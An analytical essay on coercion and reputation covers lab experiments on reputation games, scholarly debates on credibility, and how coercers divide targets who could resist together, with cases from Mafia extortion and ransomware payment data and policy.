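In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested Kreps and Wilson's theory with a lending game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender knows what the borrower did with earlier loans. Schmidt's (1994) thesis, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reanalyzes the data and gives the payoffs for one version. A lender gains 40 points if the borrower repays, loses 100 if the borrower defaults and gets 10 for not lending. An ordinary borrower gets 150 for defaulting, 60 for repaying and 10 without a loan. The experimenters gave a third of the borrowers payoffs that made them prefer to repay, and lenders couldn't tell which borrowers had them.

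In the conquest story, lending is like opening the gates, and repaying is like sparing the city afterward. The game therefore tests a reputation for keeping promises, which a coercer needs as well as a reputation for punishing.

With these payoffs, a lender should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or about 79 percent. Working backward from the last lender, as in the conquest game, we can predict that the first four lenders will always lend, and that ordinary borrowers will always repay the first three loans, to look honest, and then default more and more often.

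After many rounds of practice, people played roughly as the reputation model predicts, except that borrowers kept repaying for longer. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders came with a "homemade prior", a belief that 17 percent of ordinary borrowers would act like honest ones. This raises the lenders' starting belief that a borrower will act honestly from 33 to about 44 percent, which moves the first likely default from the fourth loan to the fifth. In further sessions no borrower had the honest payoffs, and a homemade prior of about 17 percent again fitted best.

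If people always have a doubt like this, Selten's game, in which the prior is exactly zero, may never occur in practice. With a prior of 17 percent and b = 0.5, a conqueror would need only three cities in reach to make the first surrender.

The 17 percent estimate has not held up well, however. Schmidt points out that Camerer and Weigelt based it on behavior in a single period. When he fitted several modified versions of the theory to all the data, some fitted well, but the size of the modification varied between experiments. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's with the same payoffs, but their estimates of the homemade prior were inconsistent with the earlier ones.

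Ochs and Neral also reduced what ordinary borrowers gained by defaulting. In the theory's equilibrium, a lender who is unsure lends just often enough to leave the borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. If defaulting pays less, borrowers need less reward for repaying, so lenders should lend less often. Borrowers shouldn't change their behavior, because how often they repay depends on the lenders' payoffs. By the same logic, wavering cities should surrender less often to a conqueror that loses less by sacking them. The players did respond to the change in payoffs, but neither lenders nor borrowers responded as predicted. No assumption about the players' "homemade prior", the belief they bring to the experiment that some ordinary borrowers will repay anyway, makes the theory fit these results.

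Their design differed from the original in ways that may matter. Each borrower faced the same lender for six rounds, so a lender could try to train the borrower by lending until the first default. Even so, across the experiments, ordinary borrowers repaid early loans that they would have defaulted on in a single encounter, and lenders usually kept lending to borrowers who repaid.

Lenders also sometimes lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which makes no sense if only an ordinary borrower would ever default, but makes more sense if people expect mistakes, as they do in Schmidt's model. Suppose that cities are 95 percent sure a conqueror is committed, that any army fails to carry out its orders 5 percent of the time, and that the army spares a city that refused. A committed conqueror's army would do this 5 percent of the time, and the army of an uncommitted conqueror with no more cities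 to impress would do it 95 percent of the time. The odds that the conqueror is committed therefore fall from 19:1 to 1:1, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's game they would fall to zero. If people expect mistakes, a conqueror with a strong reputation can survive an exception that would ruin a conqueror with a weak one.

### Challengers who want to see a fight

*On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing a different competitor in each of eight periods. Monopolists who would have earned more in any single period by sharing the market often fought the early competitors, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no committed types, which is roughly Selten's game. So people didn't reason backward from the last competitor as Selten's theory requires, but Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and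 Wilson's predictions.

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, recruited players at Princeton University to test whether people build reputations more eagerly when they have more challengers to deter. A third of the defenders were committed types, who earned more by fighting than by backing down. The others got 300 points if a challenger stayed out, 160 if they backed down when challenged and 70 if they fought. Some defenders faced four challengers and others eight, and everyone played the sequence four times.

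In the game with eight challengers, the theory predicts that the first three will stay out, because even an uncommitted defender would certainly fight them. In the game with four, a reputation is worth less, so uncommitted defenders should sometimes back down from the start. About 36 percent of challengers should then enter in each period, as long as nobody has seen the defender back down.

More than 80 percent of first challengers entered in the four-challenger game, and the rate in the eight-challenger game was statistically indistinguishable. Most uncommitted defenders then backed down. They did so 24 percentage points more often when they had eight challengers to deter than when they had four, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

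Reputations formed, but later than they should have. Challengers who had seen a defender back down were much more likely to enter. From the third challenger on, defenders who had never backed down deterred many challengers, even in the game with only four. Defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that period and more afterward. Tingley and Walter also ran a version with a single challenger, where only 8 percent of uncommitted defenders chose to fight, so defenders in the longer games were evidently fighting to influence later challengers.

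Nearly half the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several explained afterward that they took 160 points every time because it was more than 70. Others kept fighting up to the second-to-last challenger, long after it had stopped being worthwhile. One advised giving in only at the end, when "no one's going to see the results of your action."

Defenders fought the first challenger more often each time they repeated the game, but about half still backed down in the fourth repetition. The first challengers hardly changed their behavior, and they had good reason to keep entering. If a third of defenders always fight and fewer than half of the rest do, the chance of a fight is below two-thirds, compared with the 100 percent predicted by theory for the longer game.

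The Princeton results resemble Milgrom and Roberts's version of the game, in which a few incumbents never fight and competitors therefore test a new one early. They cast doubt on Kreps and Wilson's prediction that 17 cities would surrender to a conqueror that had never harmed anyone. Most of the Princeton players waited to see a fight before backing down, because they either didn't work out that a sensible defender would fight the first challenger or didn't trust the defender to have worked it out. A coercer without a track record should probably expect its first targets to test it too, and should expect its threats to work better after one or two punishments.

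Players had little to lose, however, since the whole session paid between $18 and $30. Citizens who might be killed have more reason to let another city defy the coercer first. Some challengers also complained that the game favored defenders, who got 300 points when a challenger stayed out, while the challenger got 95. These challengers may have entered partly to make the payoffs more equal. The defenders also chose their responses before learning whether anyone had challenged them.

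### The case for present power

Schelling thought the United States fought in Korea to save face, and that the war was worth the American lives lost because it shaped how the Soviet Union expected the United States to behave. Skeptics argue that governments learn much less from one another's past conduct than Schelling assumed.

The best-known argument that targets don't judge threats by past conduct comes from the political scientist Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005). *Selling Schelling Short*, a 2015 article on the dispute, describes the two theories Press contrasts. Under the "Past Actions" theory, leaders judge a threat by whether the threatener has kept its word before. Under the "Current Calculus" theory, which Press defends, they consider whether the threatener has the power to carry out the current threat and enough at stake to want to. One of Press's cases is the series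 of crises over Berlin, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers and let them pass. Western officials still took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

Jonathan Mercer argued in his 1996 book on reputation that an adversary can gain a reputation for toughness but will rarely get one for weakness. His explanation is psychological. People tend to attribute behavior they dislike to the other side's character and behavior they like to its circumstances. They see an adversary that stands firm as stubborn, but if it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice and don't expect it to back down next time.

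Mercer's theory implies that a conqueror's punishment and mercy would affect its reputation differently. Citizens who heard of a massacre would attribute it to the army's character and expect another. If they heard that the army had spared a town, they would attribute this to circumstances, such as a shortage of time. A newcomer could therefore gain a reputation for punishing quite easily, but would struggle to gain one for keeping its promises.

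The survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues gives some evidence against the second half of this. American respondents who read that China had kept its agreement with Vietnam trusted its promise to the United States more, even though China was the adversary in the story. But the crisis was imaginary, and people in a real one might be more suspicious.

### Crises that never happen

Historians and political scientists mostly study reputation in crises, because that is when governments write down what they think of each other's threats. But the main effect of a reputation may be to prevent crises. A government widely believed to be resolute will face few challenges, and those will come from opponents who doubt its resolve or care unusually strongly about the dispute. A researcher who looks only at crises will therefore see mainly the cases in which a reputation failed to deter a challenge.

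Counting only explicit demands can make a fearsome reputation look like a disadvantage when it is an advantage. Suppose a conqueror with such a reputation approaches 100 cities. Ninety send tribute before it asks. It makes demands on the other ten, and two give in. A conqueror without a record has to make demands on all 100 cities, and 40 give in. The feared conqueror's explicit demands succeed 20 percent of the time and the unknown one's 40 percent, but 92 cities have submitted to the feared conqueror and only 40 to the unknown one.

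In 2015 Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered skeptics who doubt that past conduct matters. They looked at which governments faced challenges at all and found that those that had recently backed down faced more of them. They also argued that nobody can observe how much a government cares about an island or an ally, so other governments estimate it partly from what that government did before. A leader who seems to weigh only present interests may therefore be relying on past conduct without mentioning it.

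The selection argument can excuse almost any absence of evidence, because a reputation that doesn't appear in the documents may have worked too well to leave a trace. Evidence from settings other than crises is therefore more useful than another reading of the same crises. Tingley and Walter cite earlier work in which governments that had been tough on one separatist group deterred later ones. These cases also resemble one another, since the same government faces similar demands from groups inside its borders.

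### Whose experience counts

Much of the disagreement may come from asking whether reputation matters in every dispute. *Selling Schelling Short* argues that Schelling's critics treated his remarks about the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union as claims about all disputes. According to the article, reputation matters most when the same two governments expect to face each other again, but it can also matter in similar crises with other governments.

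The article's main case is Syria. In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons there a red line. A year later the Syrian military killed some 1,400 people with sarin gas. Commentators cited Press and Mercer to argue that ignoring the red line would not hurt American credibility. Obama threatened air strikes, and the Syrian government agreed to give up its chemical stockpile. The article counts this as a successful threat even though, by the critics' own account, the United States had too little at stake for it to be credible. But Syria's leaders could also see that the United States had the power to carry out air strikes easily, whatever its past conduct. Attacks with chlorine, which wasn't part of the declared stockpile, followed.

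*International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) offers a model in which either side can be right. A government faces two disputes, and its willingness to fight in the first carries over only partly to the second. If hardly any of it carries over, observers learn nothing useful about the second dispute from the government's conduct in the first, and the skeptics are right. Argentina made the mistake of relying on past conduct in 1982. Britain had given up most of its other colonies and seemed to care little about the Falkland Islands, but it fought to get them back.

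A reputation also fails to form in this model if willingness carries over almost completely. A reluctant government reveals its reluctance by accepting a poor offer, so it wants compensation for the reputation it gives up. If it expects to be just as reluctant next time, it values looking tough so much that it will refuse any offer the challenger is willing to make. A reputation can therefore form only if willingness is lasting enough to be worth learning about but changeable enough that a reluctant government will risk revealing its reluctance.

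Sartori also explains why reputations form more easily when the same two governments meet repeatedly. A challenger that will face the defender again has a reason to provoke it, because it can use what it learns about the defender's resolve. A challenger that will never return has no such reason, since only others could use the information. Neighbors who expect to live beside a newcomer for years should therefore test it more often than a city that it only passes on the march would.

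According to Sartori, the historical studies mostly fit this pattern, with stronger effects within a region or against the same opponent. Press's findings are an awkward exception because his cases include repeated crises with the same opponent, Nazi Germany.

Evidence from economic sanctions also supports the idea that records matter. In *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, Kleinberg (2008) found that governments that had carried out their earlier threats of sanctions got more from new ones, even after allowing for other explanations such as the cost of the sanctions. Sanctions are a useful test because governments threaten them often, so targets have more past conduct to study than they do with wars.

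Kleinberg's opening example is the American threat to end China's normal trading status, which came up for renewal every year. After the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, human rights groups and their allies in Congress pushed to withhold it unless China changed its conduct. China didn't yield and the United States renewed the status anyway, so China had several years of evidence that the threat was empty. In 1994 President Bill Clinton stopped tying the status to human rights, and in 2000 it became permanent.

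The same example also fits the skeptics' view. A business group estimated that ending the status would cost 100,000 American jobs, and companies lobbied openly to keep it, so Chinese officials could have predicted the outcome from American interests alone. Governments that regularly impose the sanctions they threaten may be those that lose least by it, and a target might give in because it can see this rather than because of their record. A statistical study can control for the costs it measures, but the target may know about others.

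### What a stranger loses by being unknown

If the skeptics are right, a missing track record is a small handicap. Citizens would judge the army outside by its strength and what it stands to gain, and ignore what happened elsewhere. A newcomer would gain more from bringing extra soldiers than from burning a village. This fits Post and Sechser's finding that mobilization helps threats by changing the military balance.

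But Press's theory works best for governments that know each other well. American and Soviet leaders could draw on decades of diplomacy, geography and public argument to judge what Berlin was worth to the other side. Citizens facing an unknown army can estimate its size by counting its tents, but they can't do the calculation Press describes if they can't tell whether it needs their city as a base or is just passing through. A newcomer is therefore at a disadvantage even on the skeptics' account, although it could reduce that disadvantage by making its interests clear, for example by asking for something it obviously needs.

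If the skeptics' critics are right, early conduct matters, but its effect depends on how similar the next target thinks it is to the last one. Suppose a city is the last within the army's reach, so only a committed army would sack it. The citizens initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the army is committed. If they thought their city was just like another town the army had sacked, that belief would rise to 60 percent and, with b = 0.5, they would surrender. But suppose they think there is only a 50 percent chance that the army's attitude to the other town carries over to theirs, and that otherwise the chance it is committed is still 10 percent. Their belief is then 35 percent, halfway between 60 and 10, so they refuse.

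Sacking more towns may not persuade a city to surrender. If its citizens put the chance that the army's attitude carries over to them at 40 percent, then even certainty about how it treats other towns leaves their belief in its threat at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 percent. They would not surrender however many other towns it sacked. The limit on how many refusals a conqueror can meet, which was six with a prior of 1 percent and b = 0.5, holds only if each city treats the army's conduct toward the others as fully relevant to itself.

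A newcomer can't expect to convince a large city of much by taking a small, weakly defended town, or to convince a neutral of much by punishing a rebel. Alexander's destruction of Thebes in 335 BC frightened the rest of Greece partly because the other cities had similar walls and similar quarrels with him. The coercer's leader may matter too. Danielle Lupton argues in a 2020 book on reputations for resolve that leaders acquire reputations separate from their countries', and that their early dealings with an opponent count heavily. Greeks who had fought Philip, for example, still had to learn how Alexander would act.

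## When targets refuse together

So far each city has decided alone whether to believe the army. An army can be in only so many places at once, so each additional city that refuses lowers the chance that the army will punish any particular one. Refusal is therefore partly a public good, because the city that refuses takes the risk but its neighbors share the benefit even if they did nothing to provide it.

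### Ten cities and two sacks

Suppose an army demands that ten cities surrender, and everyone knows it has time to sack only two of them before winter. As before, a city loses 50 if it surrenders and 100 if it is sacked. The army will sack as many refusers as it can, picking them at random.

| Cities refusing | Chance of a sack for each refuser | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100 |
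| 3 | 67% | 67 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 |
| 5 | 40% | 40 |
| 10 | 20% | 20 |

A city that surrenders loses 50 and a lone refuser loses 100, so if nine cities surrender, the tenth should too. But if all ten refuse, each expects to lose only 20, and none would do better by surrendering. Both outcomes are stable, and refusing is better than surrendering once more than four cities refuse. In total, the cities lose 500 if all surrender and 200 if all refuse.

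It is hard to get from general surrender to general refusal one city at a time. If two cities are refusing and a third joins them, the third expects to lose 67, which is 17 more than it would lose by surrendering. Joining also lowers the other two cities' expected losses by 33 each, but a city that cares only about itself won't lose an extra 17 to help them.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can bring down a stag only if enough of them take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who expects the others to leave should hunt rabbits. A city may refuse without being sure its neighbors will. If it thinks each of the other nine is 30 percent likely to refuse, independently of the rest, it expects to lose about 61 by refusing, so it surrenders. At 40 percent it expects to lose about 49, so it refuses. A rumor that two neighbors have already sent envoys to the army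 could then be enough to make it surrender.

If an army can punish c out of n cities, refusing together beats surrendering together when c/n is less than b, the critical risk. With b = 0.5, ten cities do better by refusing together unless the army can sack at least five of them.

### Announcing the order

The army can break this resistance without getting any stronger. It publishes a list of the ten cities and promises to sack the first two on the list that refuse. The top two cities will each lose 100 if they refuse, whatever the others do, so they open their gates. The third and fourth foresee this and realize that they would then be the first two refusers, so they open their gates too. The same reasoning runs down to the tenth. All ten surrender, although the army could have sacked only two, and the same method would work if it could sack only one.

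A new coercer has no record of sticking to an announced order of targets, but it may not need to announce one. An army on the march reaches one city before the next, so anyone with a map can work out the order.

The threat works on cities lower on the list only if they trust the ones above them to give in. Suppose the third and seventh cities would rather burn than surrender. The army will use its two sacks on them, so the last three cities can refuse safely, and only the other five surrender. The army would do better to put stubborn cities at the bottom, if it knew which they were. The list also works only if the army is good at sieges. If it has only a 40 percent chance of taking a wall, the first city expects to lose 40 by refusing, so it refuses.

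### Separate deals

An army that can't choose whom it will sack can still ask for less from some cities than from others. In a chapter of Porcellacchia's *Essays in Economic History and Political Economy* (2022), he and Matteo Camboni analyze a ruler whose subjects are more likely to escape a tax when more of them resist. They find that the ruler does best by ranking groups of subjects and taxing the higher ranks less, even if the groups are identical. Each group's tax is low enough that it would pay even if every group ranked below it resisted.

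With ten cities and random punishment, the army asks the first for 20, the amount that city would expect to lose if all ten refused. The second city knows the first has settled and at most nine can refuse, so it pays 22. The next four pay 25, 29, 33 and 40. Only four cities are then left, too few to make refusal worthwhile, and each pays the full 50. If the army gains what the cities lose, it collects 369 instead of 500 and never fights.

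Porcellacchia finds that a ruler should favor groups that are militarily strong relative to what they stand to lose, and gives the example of Louis XI of France, who used favoritism to avoid facing a coalition of his great nobles. The model also implies that the poorest and worst-treated groups are the most likely to rebel, because they got the worst terms.

Economists know the same trick from exclusive contracts, in which a seller gets customers to promise not to buy from a rival. The American jurist Robert Bork argued that such contracts couldn't be a profitable way to monopolize a market. *Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim, 1998) recounts his reasoning that a seller already charging all that its goods are worth can't also get customers to agree to exclusivity they don't want unless it compensates them.

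Bork's argument assumes that the seller has to compensate every shop. Suppose ten shops would each gain 50 if a rival entered the market, the existing seller would lose 40 per shop, and the rival needs at least five customers to survive. Compensating all ten shops would cost the seller 500, more than the 400 it would lose. But it can pay six shops 50 each, for 300, to sign exclusive contracts. The rival then has only four possible customers and stays out, and the other four shops get nothing. If every shop expects the others to sign, the seller has to pay almost nothing.

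*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) treats these tactics as one family. It starts from stag hunts and from repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains in the short run by letting the others down. It then adds an outsider who will suffer if the players cooperate, and who can sabotage their communications, bribe some of them or impose penalties. All three would work on the ten cities. Stopping the messengers keeps each city unsure what the others will do, a separate deal is a bribe, and the list directs the penalty at whichever city should give in first.

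Posner and colleagues apply the idea to labor law, imperialism and antitrust, among other things, and they don't assume that dividing people is always bad. A prosecutor who promises leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess divides the cartel as the army divides the cities, and most people would approve.

### Sharing the loss

The cities can defeat the list if they agree beforehand to share the damage. Suppose each puts 20 into a common fund, 200 in all, which pays 100 to each city the army sacks. Every city then loses 20, including the two at the top of the list. Since surrender costs 50, those two refuse, and so do the cities below them.

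The agreement has to be binding, because once the army has sacked two cities and gone home, the other eight would rather keep their money. If only five of them pay, each sacked city recovers 50 and ends up no better off than if it had surrendered, so at least six have to pay. The city at the top of the list has to believe that they will before the army arrives. Collecting the money in advance would help.

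A fund also can't replace everything. Suppose money can replace only half of what a city loses in a sack, because the other half is lives. Each city then pays 10 into the fund, and a sacked city also loses 50 that nobody can restore, for a total loss of 60. The first city on the list surrenders, and the others follow. Pools should therefore work better against people who threaten property than against people who threaten lives.

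If the pool holds, an uncommitted army may not sack anyone, since a sack would no longer frighten the other cities into surrendering. In Porcellacchia's model, when the subjects' solidarity is credible, the ruler stops trying to divide them and bargains with them as a bloc. The bloc gets better terms, partly at the expense of the groups outside it. If the solidarity isn't credible, the ruler keeps dealing with the groups separately and sometimes has to fight several at once.

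### When letting one go is not weakness

In Kreps and Wilson's game, every later city refuses once the conqueror has let one refuser go. The cities might hope to use this by having one of them refuse first. If it survives, the others would know that they could safely refuse too.

They could be wrong about that. Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) changes the game so that fighting uses up the punisher's strength. Suppose two cities decide in turn whether to pay a tribute of 12, and a fight costs each side 10. A strong army can take the tribute by force, for a net gain of 2, but a second fight would yield only half as much, for a net loss of 4. A weak army gets nothing by fighting. The cities think there is a 60 percent chance that the army is strong.

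If the army fights the first city, the second refuses because it knows that even a strong army won't fight again. A strong army then gains 2 in all. If the army spares the first city, the second faces a fresh army. It expects to lose 0.6 × 22 = 13.2 by refusing, so it pays the 12. Both a strong army and a weak one do better to spare the first city, so sparing it reveals nothing about which kind of army it is.

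Treisman shows that this kind of appeasement can work only if the targets already think the punisher is more likely strong than weak, so it won't work for a newcomer whom everyone takes for a bluffer. Fights must also use up a lot of resources. Treisman assumes that fighting weakens the winner, although he mentions that it could instead make the winner stronger. An army that lives on plunder and drives captives ahead of it, as Genghis Khan's did, may be more dangerous after sacking two cities than before sacking any.

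Even so, Treisman gives a reason for cities to hesitate before treating one refusal as the start of a general revolt. He finds the idea in Thucydides, whose Pericles urged the Athenians to give up their land to the Spartans without a fight, because their subject cities would revolt if Athens had too few troops left to send against them. Machiavelli warned rulers that giving in to threats invites more of them, but he added that a ruler with several enemies does better to give some possessions to one of them to detach it from the alliance.

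When Treisman's punisher can set its own demands, it asks for less from opponents who lose little by fighting, as the coercer in Sechser's bargaining model does.

### Whether fear scatters or unites

A frightening demonstration can lead targets to make separate deals, as the destruction of Thebes led most of Greece to do, or convince them to fight together. The outcome depends mainly on how the demonstration changes c (the number of targets the coercer seems able to punish) and b.

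Suppose the army sacks a city so quickly that the others raise their estimate of how many it could sack from two to six. If all ten refuse, each now expects to lose 60, so refusing together is no longer better than surrendering, and the cities stop cooperating. Suppose instead that the army sacks a city that had already surrendered, and the others now think it has only a 20 percent chance of keeping its word. A city that surrenders then loses 90 on average, so b is 0.9. Three cities are enough to make refusal worthwhile, instead of five, and refusing together makes sense even if the army could sack eight of the ten.

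A coercer's cruelty to those who resist tends to divide the other targets as long as surrender still looks safe, but they tend to unite if it is cruel to those who surrendered. They are also more likely to unite when the coercer is far away or distracted, because it seems able to punish fewer of them. Sparta, for example, revolted in 331 BC while Macedon was fighting elsewhere.

Rivalries can keep targets from uniting even when the numbers favor refusing. The Phocians and Plataeans wanted to see Thebes fall. Suppose a city that surrenders can expect a share of its neighbors' plunder worth 35. Surrendering then costs it 15, less than the 20 it would lose if everyone refused, so it surrenders even if all the others refuse. Six such cities would be enough to break the coalition of ten.

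A coercer might therefore want to stir up such rivalries, but doing so can reduce what it gains. The political science blog Duck of Minerva describes a model in which people who fight one another produce less, so a conqueror that creates divisions gets a larger share of a smaller output and always ends up worse off. Exploiting existing divisions works better, but the conqueror would still gain more from a united population. The model concerns how much a conqueror can extract once it is in charge, which may not be the main concern of an army that has yet to win.

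### Paying the Mafia

Sicilian shopkeepers have faced a version of the ten cities' problem for more than a century, because the Mafia can't burn every shop in Palermo. *Payment, Protection and Punishment* (Smith and Varese, 2001) models mafiosi's repeated demands for money from the owners of shops and other fixed businesses. The owners pay because they fear punishment, but their willingness to pay attracts "fakers," ordinary criminals who pretend to be the Mafia and ask for money too.

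A coercer without a reputation can use someone else's by impersonating them. Suppose paying costs a shopkeeper 50, a burned shop costs 100, and 80 percent of the people making demands are really from the Mafia. Every shopkeeper pays, which attracts more fakers. Once half of the demands are fake, paying is no longer clearly worthwhile, and some shopkeepers refuse, to test whether the threat is real. The Mafia then has to punish some of them to show that it is. In Smith and Varese's model, violence comes both from the Mafia's need to maintain its reputation and from entrepreneurs' attempts to filter out the fakers.

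A shopkeeper who refuses to pay a faker helps other shopkeepers by making faking less profitable. Paying can also hurt others directly. The economist Oriana Bandiera studied 19th-century Sicily, where landowners bought protection from the Mafia even though its existence harmed them as a class. She argues that a thief who found one estate protected would go on to the next, so each landowner who paid gave the others more reason to pay.

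The sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that the Mafia has lasted partly by exploiting and reinforcing distrust. He draws on an older account that traces this distrust to the Spanish Habsburgs, who divided their subjects in Sicily and Naples by means such as manipulating information and encouraging ties of dependence at the expense of solidarity between equals. If this is right, the Mafia inherited targets who already distrusted each other.

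In January 1991 Libero Grassi, a clothing manufacturer in Palermo, published an open letter in a local newspaper telling his extortionists that he would not pay. Few other business owners supported him, and the Mafia killed him that August. Within months Italy created a public fund to compensate people who lose property because they refuse extortion demands. The government finances it largely through a levy on insurance premiums, so, much like the binding pool in the ten-city example, nobody can withhold contributions afterward.

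In 2004 a group of young people in Palermo covered the city with stickers saying that a people who pay protection money are a people without dignity. They founded a movement called Addiopizzo, from *pizzo*, the local word for such payments. Businesses that join promise publicly not to pay, and customers promise to shop with them. The first list of members, published in 2006, had about 100 businesses, and the number later passed 1,000.

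A public list of businesses that refuse addresses the stag hunt problem because each business can see how many others are refusing. Customers' support reduces what listed businesses lose by refusing, and punishing them is riskier because they are likely to report threats to the police. According to Italian press reports, police have recorded mafiosi advising each other to leave listed businesses alone.

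That is encouraging, but it doesn't clearly show that organized refusal works. The businesses that joined may have been those with the least to fear. Police also arrested several of the most important bosses in those years, including Bernardo Provenzano in 2006 and Salvatore Lo Piccolo in 2007, which may have left the Mafia less able to punish anyone. And because 1,000 is a small fraction of Palermo's businesses, the Mafia can avoid members and go on collecting from everyone else.

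### Ransomware from strangers

Ransomware gangs lock an organization's files, steal them, or both, and demand money. Their attacks provide the best modern data on paying coercers without a track record, because new gangs appear all the time.

Locking files solves much of a newcomer's credibility problem because the victim is already being harmed and will be until someone restores the files. The promise to unlock them is also fairly easy to check, and attackers commonly unlock one or two for free to show that they can. An attacker that has only stolen data has to persuade the victim that it would publish the data if refused and delete it if paid.

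A newcomer can also borrow a name, much as Smith and Varese's fakers do. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) warns victims against assuming that they know who has their data, since "brand names can be borrowed." Its figures come from cases handled by Coveware, a Veeam-owned firm that advises victims and negotiates with attackers. Some developers license their software to other criminals in a kind of franchise. Dharma, one such product, was fairly reliable, so a victim who knew nothing about the people using it could still base expectations on the software.

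Attackers working alone or in very small groups, whom Coveware calls lone wolves, made up 17 percent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13 percent in the first. They were the largest category, though their share of payments may not have risen as well. Coveware advises victims in such cases to go slowly, ask for samples of the data, test the attacker's claims and not overreact to deadlines.

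Established groups seem to have some advantage. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that victims pay the Akira group more often than average. But Akira also asks for less than average, which would make victims more willing to pay regardless of its record.

Victims of CL0P paid less often over three campaigns, even though the gang was well known. CL0P stole data from many organizations at once by attacking file-transfer software they all used. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that close to 20 percent of the 100 to 150 organizations hit in an early campaign paid. A few months later the gang hit 2,000 to 3,000 organizations by exploiting a program called MOVEit, and about 2.5 percent paid. Because the second campaign was so much larger, it probably still brought in more payers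 than the first, roughly 50 to 75 compared with 20 to 30. In a 2024 campaign with several hundred victims, Coveware recorded no payments.

### Fewer victims pay

The proportion of Coveware's clients who pay has fallen almost without interruption.

| Period | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% |
| 2020 | 70% |
| 2021 | 49% |
| 2022 | 41% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 30% |
| 2025 | 24% |
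| First quarter of 2026 | 23% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 19% |

The payment rate for victims who only had data stolen was 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026, also a record low. One firm handled all these cases, and Veeam says they aren't a representative sample. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organizations had suffered an attack, gives a much higher rate of 48 percent among organizations whose files the attackers had encrypted. Part of the gap probably comes from the mix of cases, since Coveware also counts thefts, and organizations that hire a professional negotiator may be better prepared to refuse.

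The decline looks more like thousands of organizations separately reaching the same conclusion than like solidarity. Companies with good backups can restore locked files themselves, so they lose less by refusing. Victims have also learned to distrust promises. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that police who took down the LockBit gang in February 2024 found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Many advisers had told victims that the gang had a strong financial reason to keep its word. The reputation models would have supported the same advice, but they assume that customers can see a broken promise, and nobody outside LockBit could see whether it had deleted a file.

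In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market intelligence company. Somebody reportedly paid Icarus to delete them. Another criminal group then turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the victims, and made its own demands. Icarus apparently got paid despite being almost unknown, but the next new group may find that harder.

Ransomware has remained profitable even as payment rates have fallen. In the same quarter, the average payment rose 176 percent, to about $1.9 million, while the median halved to $150,000. The average rose mainly because of a few very large payments, many of them from prominent law firms after a group called Silent Ransom threatened to publish their clients' confidential files. As ordinary victims refuse, attackers can look for those with the most to lose.

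Ransomware victims also lack the safety in numbers that protects the ten cities, because an attacker can easily publish stolen files and so can punish every victim that refuses. The benefit of refusing comes later and goes mostly to other people, when criminals find the business less rewarding and attack less often. Refusal is therefore closer to a pure public good, and the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt. The British Home Office similarly says that paying can seem a necessary evil to the victim but makes ransomware more lucrative and more widespread.

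A victim can also have a strong financial reason to pay. According to Veeam, attackers hit two large casino companies within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of disruption. Ransomware victims still bring up the comparison years later.

### Pledges and bans

If individual victims have too little reason to refuse, governments can try to bind them to refusing. In 2023 the members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group that the United States convenes, agreed in a statement that institutions under the authority of their national governments should not pay ransoms. According to Cybersecurity Dive, all 50 members endorsed the statement, including the European Union and Interpol.

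The Counter Ransomware Initiative's *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* (2023) says that institutions under national governments "should not" pay ransoms, but it only discourages everyone else from paying. IT World Canada pointed out that the statement doesn't commit its signatories to stopping businesses, cities or provinces from paying. American officials had considered a general ban on ransom payments and decided against it.

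The members did add something like a compensation pool. In a separate statement from the same meeting, the Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023) promised to help any member respond if ransomware hit its government or essential services. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Convenes Fourth Global Gathering to Counter Ransomware* (2024) announced a fund for rapid assistance after attacks, with contributions from members and companies. The initiative had 74 members by October 2025. These measures help with recovery, but a victim that refuses to pay still bears most of its own loss.

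Any effect of the pledge is hard to see in the payment figures. Coveware's payment rate had already fallen from 77 to 37 percent by 2023, and it kept falling afterward at about the same pace, apart from a rise to 36 percent in the second quarter of 2024. The pledge doesn't cover private organizations, which probably make up most of Coveware's clients. It also doesn't cover state and local governments, which were the most likely of any group in Sophos's survey to pay, at 72 percent.

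Some American states have gone further. North Carolina forbids its public bodies to pay attackers or even communicate with them. Florida and Tennessee also restrict payments, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024). An official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* said that North Carolina's law takes the decision "off the table," which is the purpose of committing in advance not to pay. In 2022, StateScoop called the laws untested, and there still seems to be no published study of whether attackers avoid public bodies in those states.

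Britain plans to try something larger. On December 3, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced a ban on ransom payments by the public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Medium and large organizations would have to report attacks. The government intends to include these measures in its National Security Bill, so they aren't yet law.

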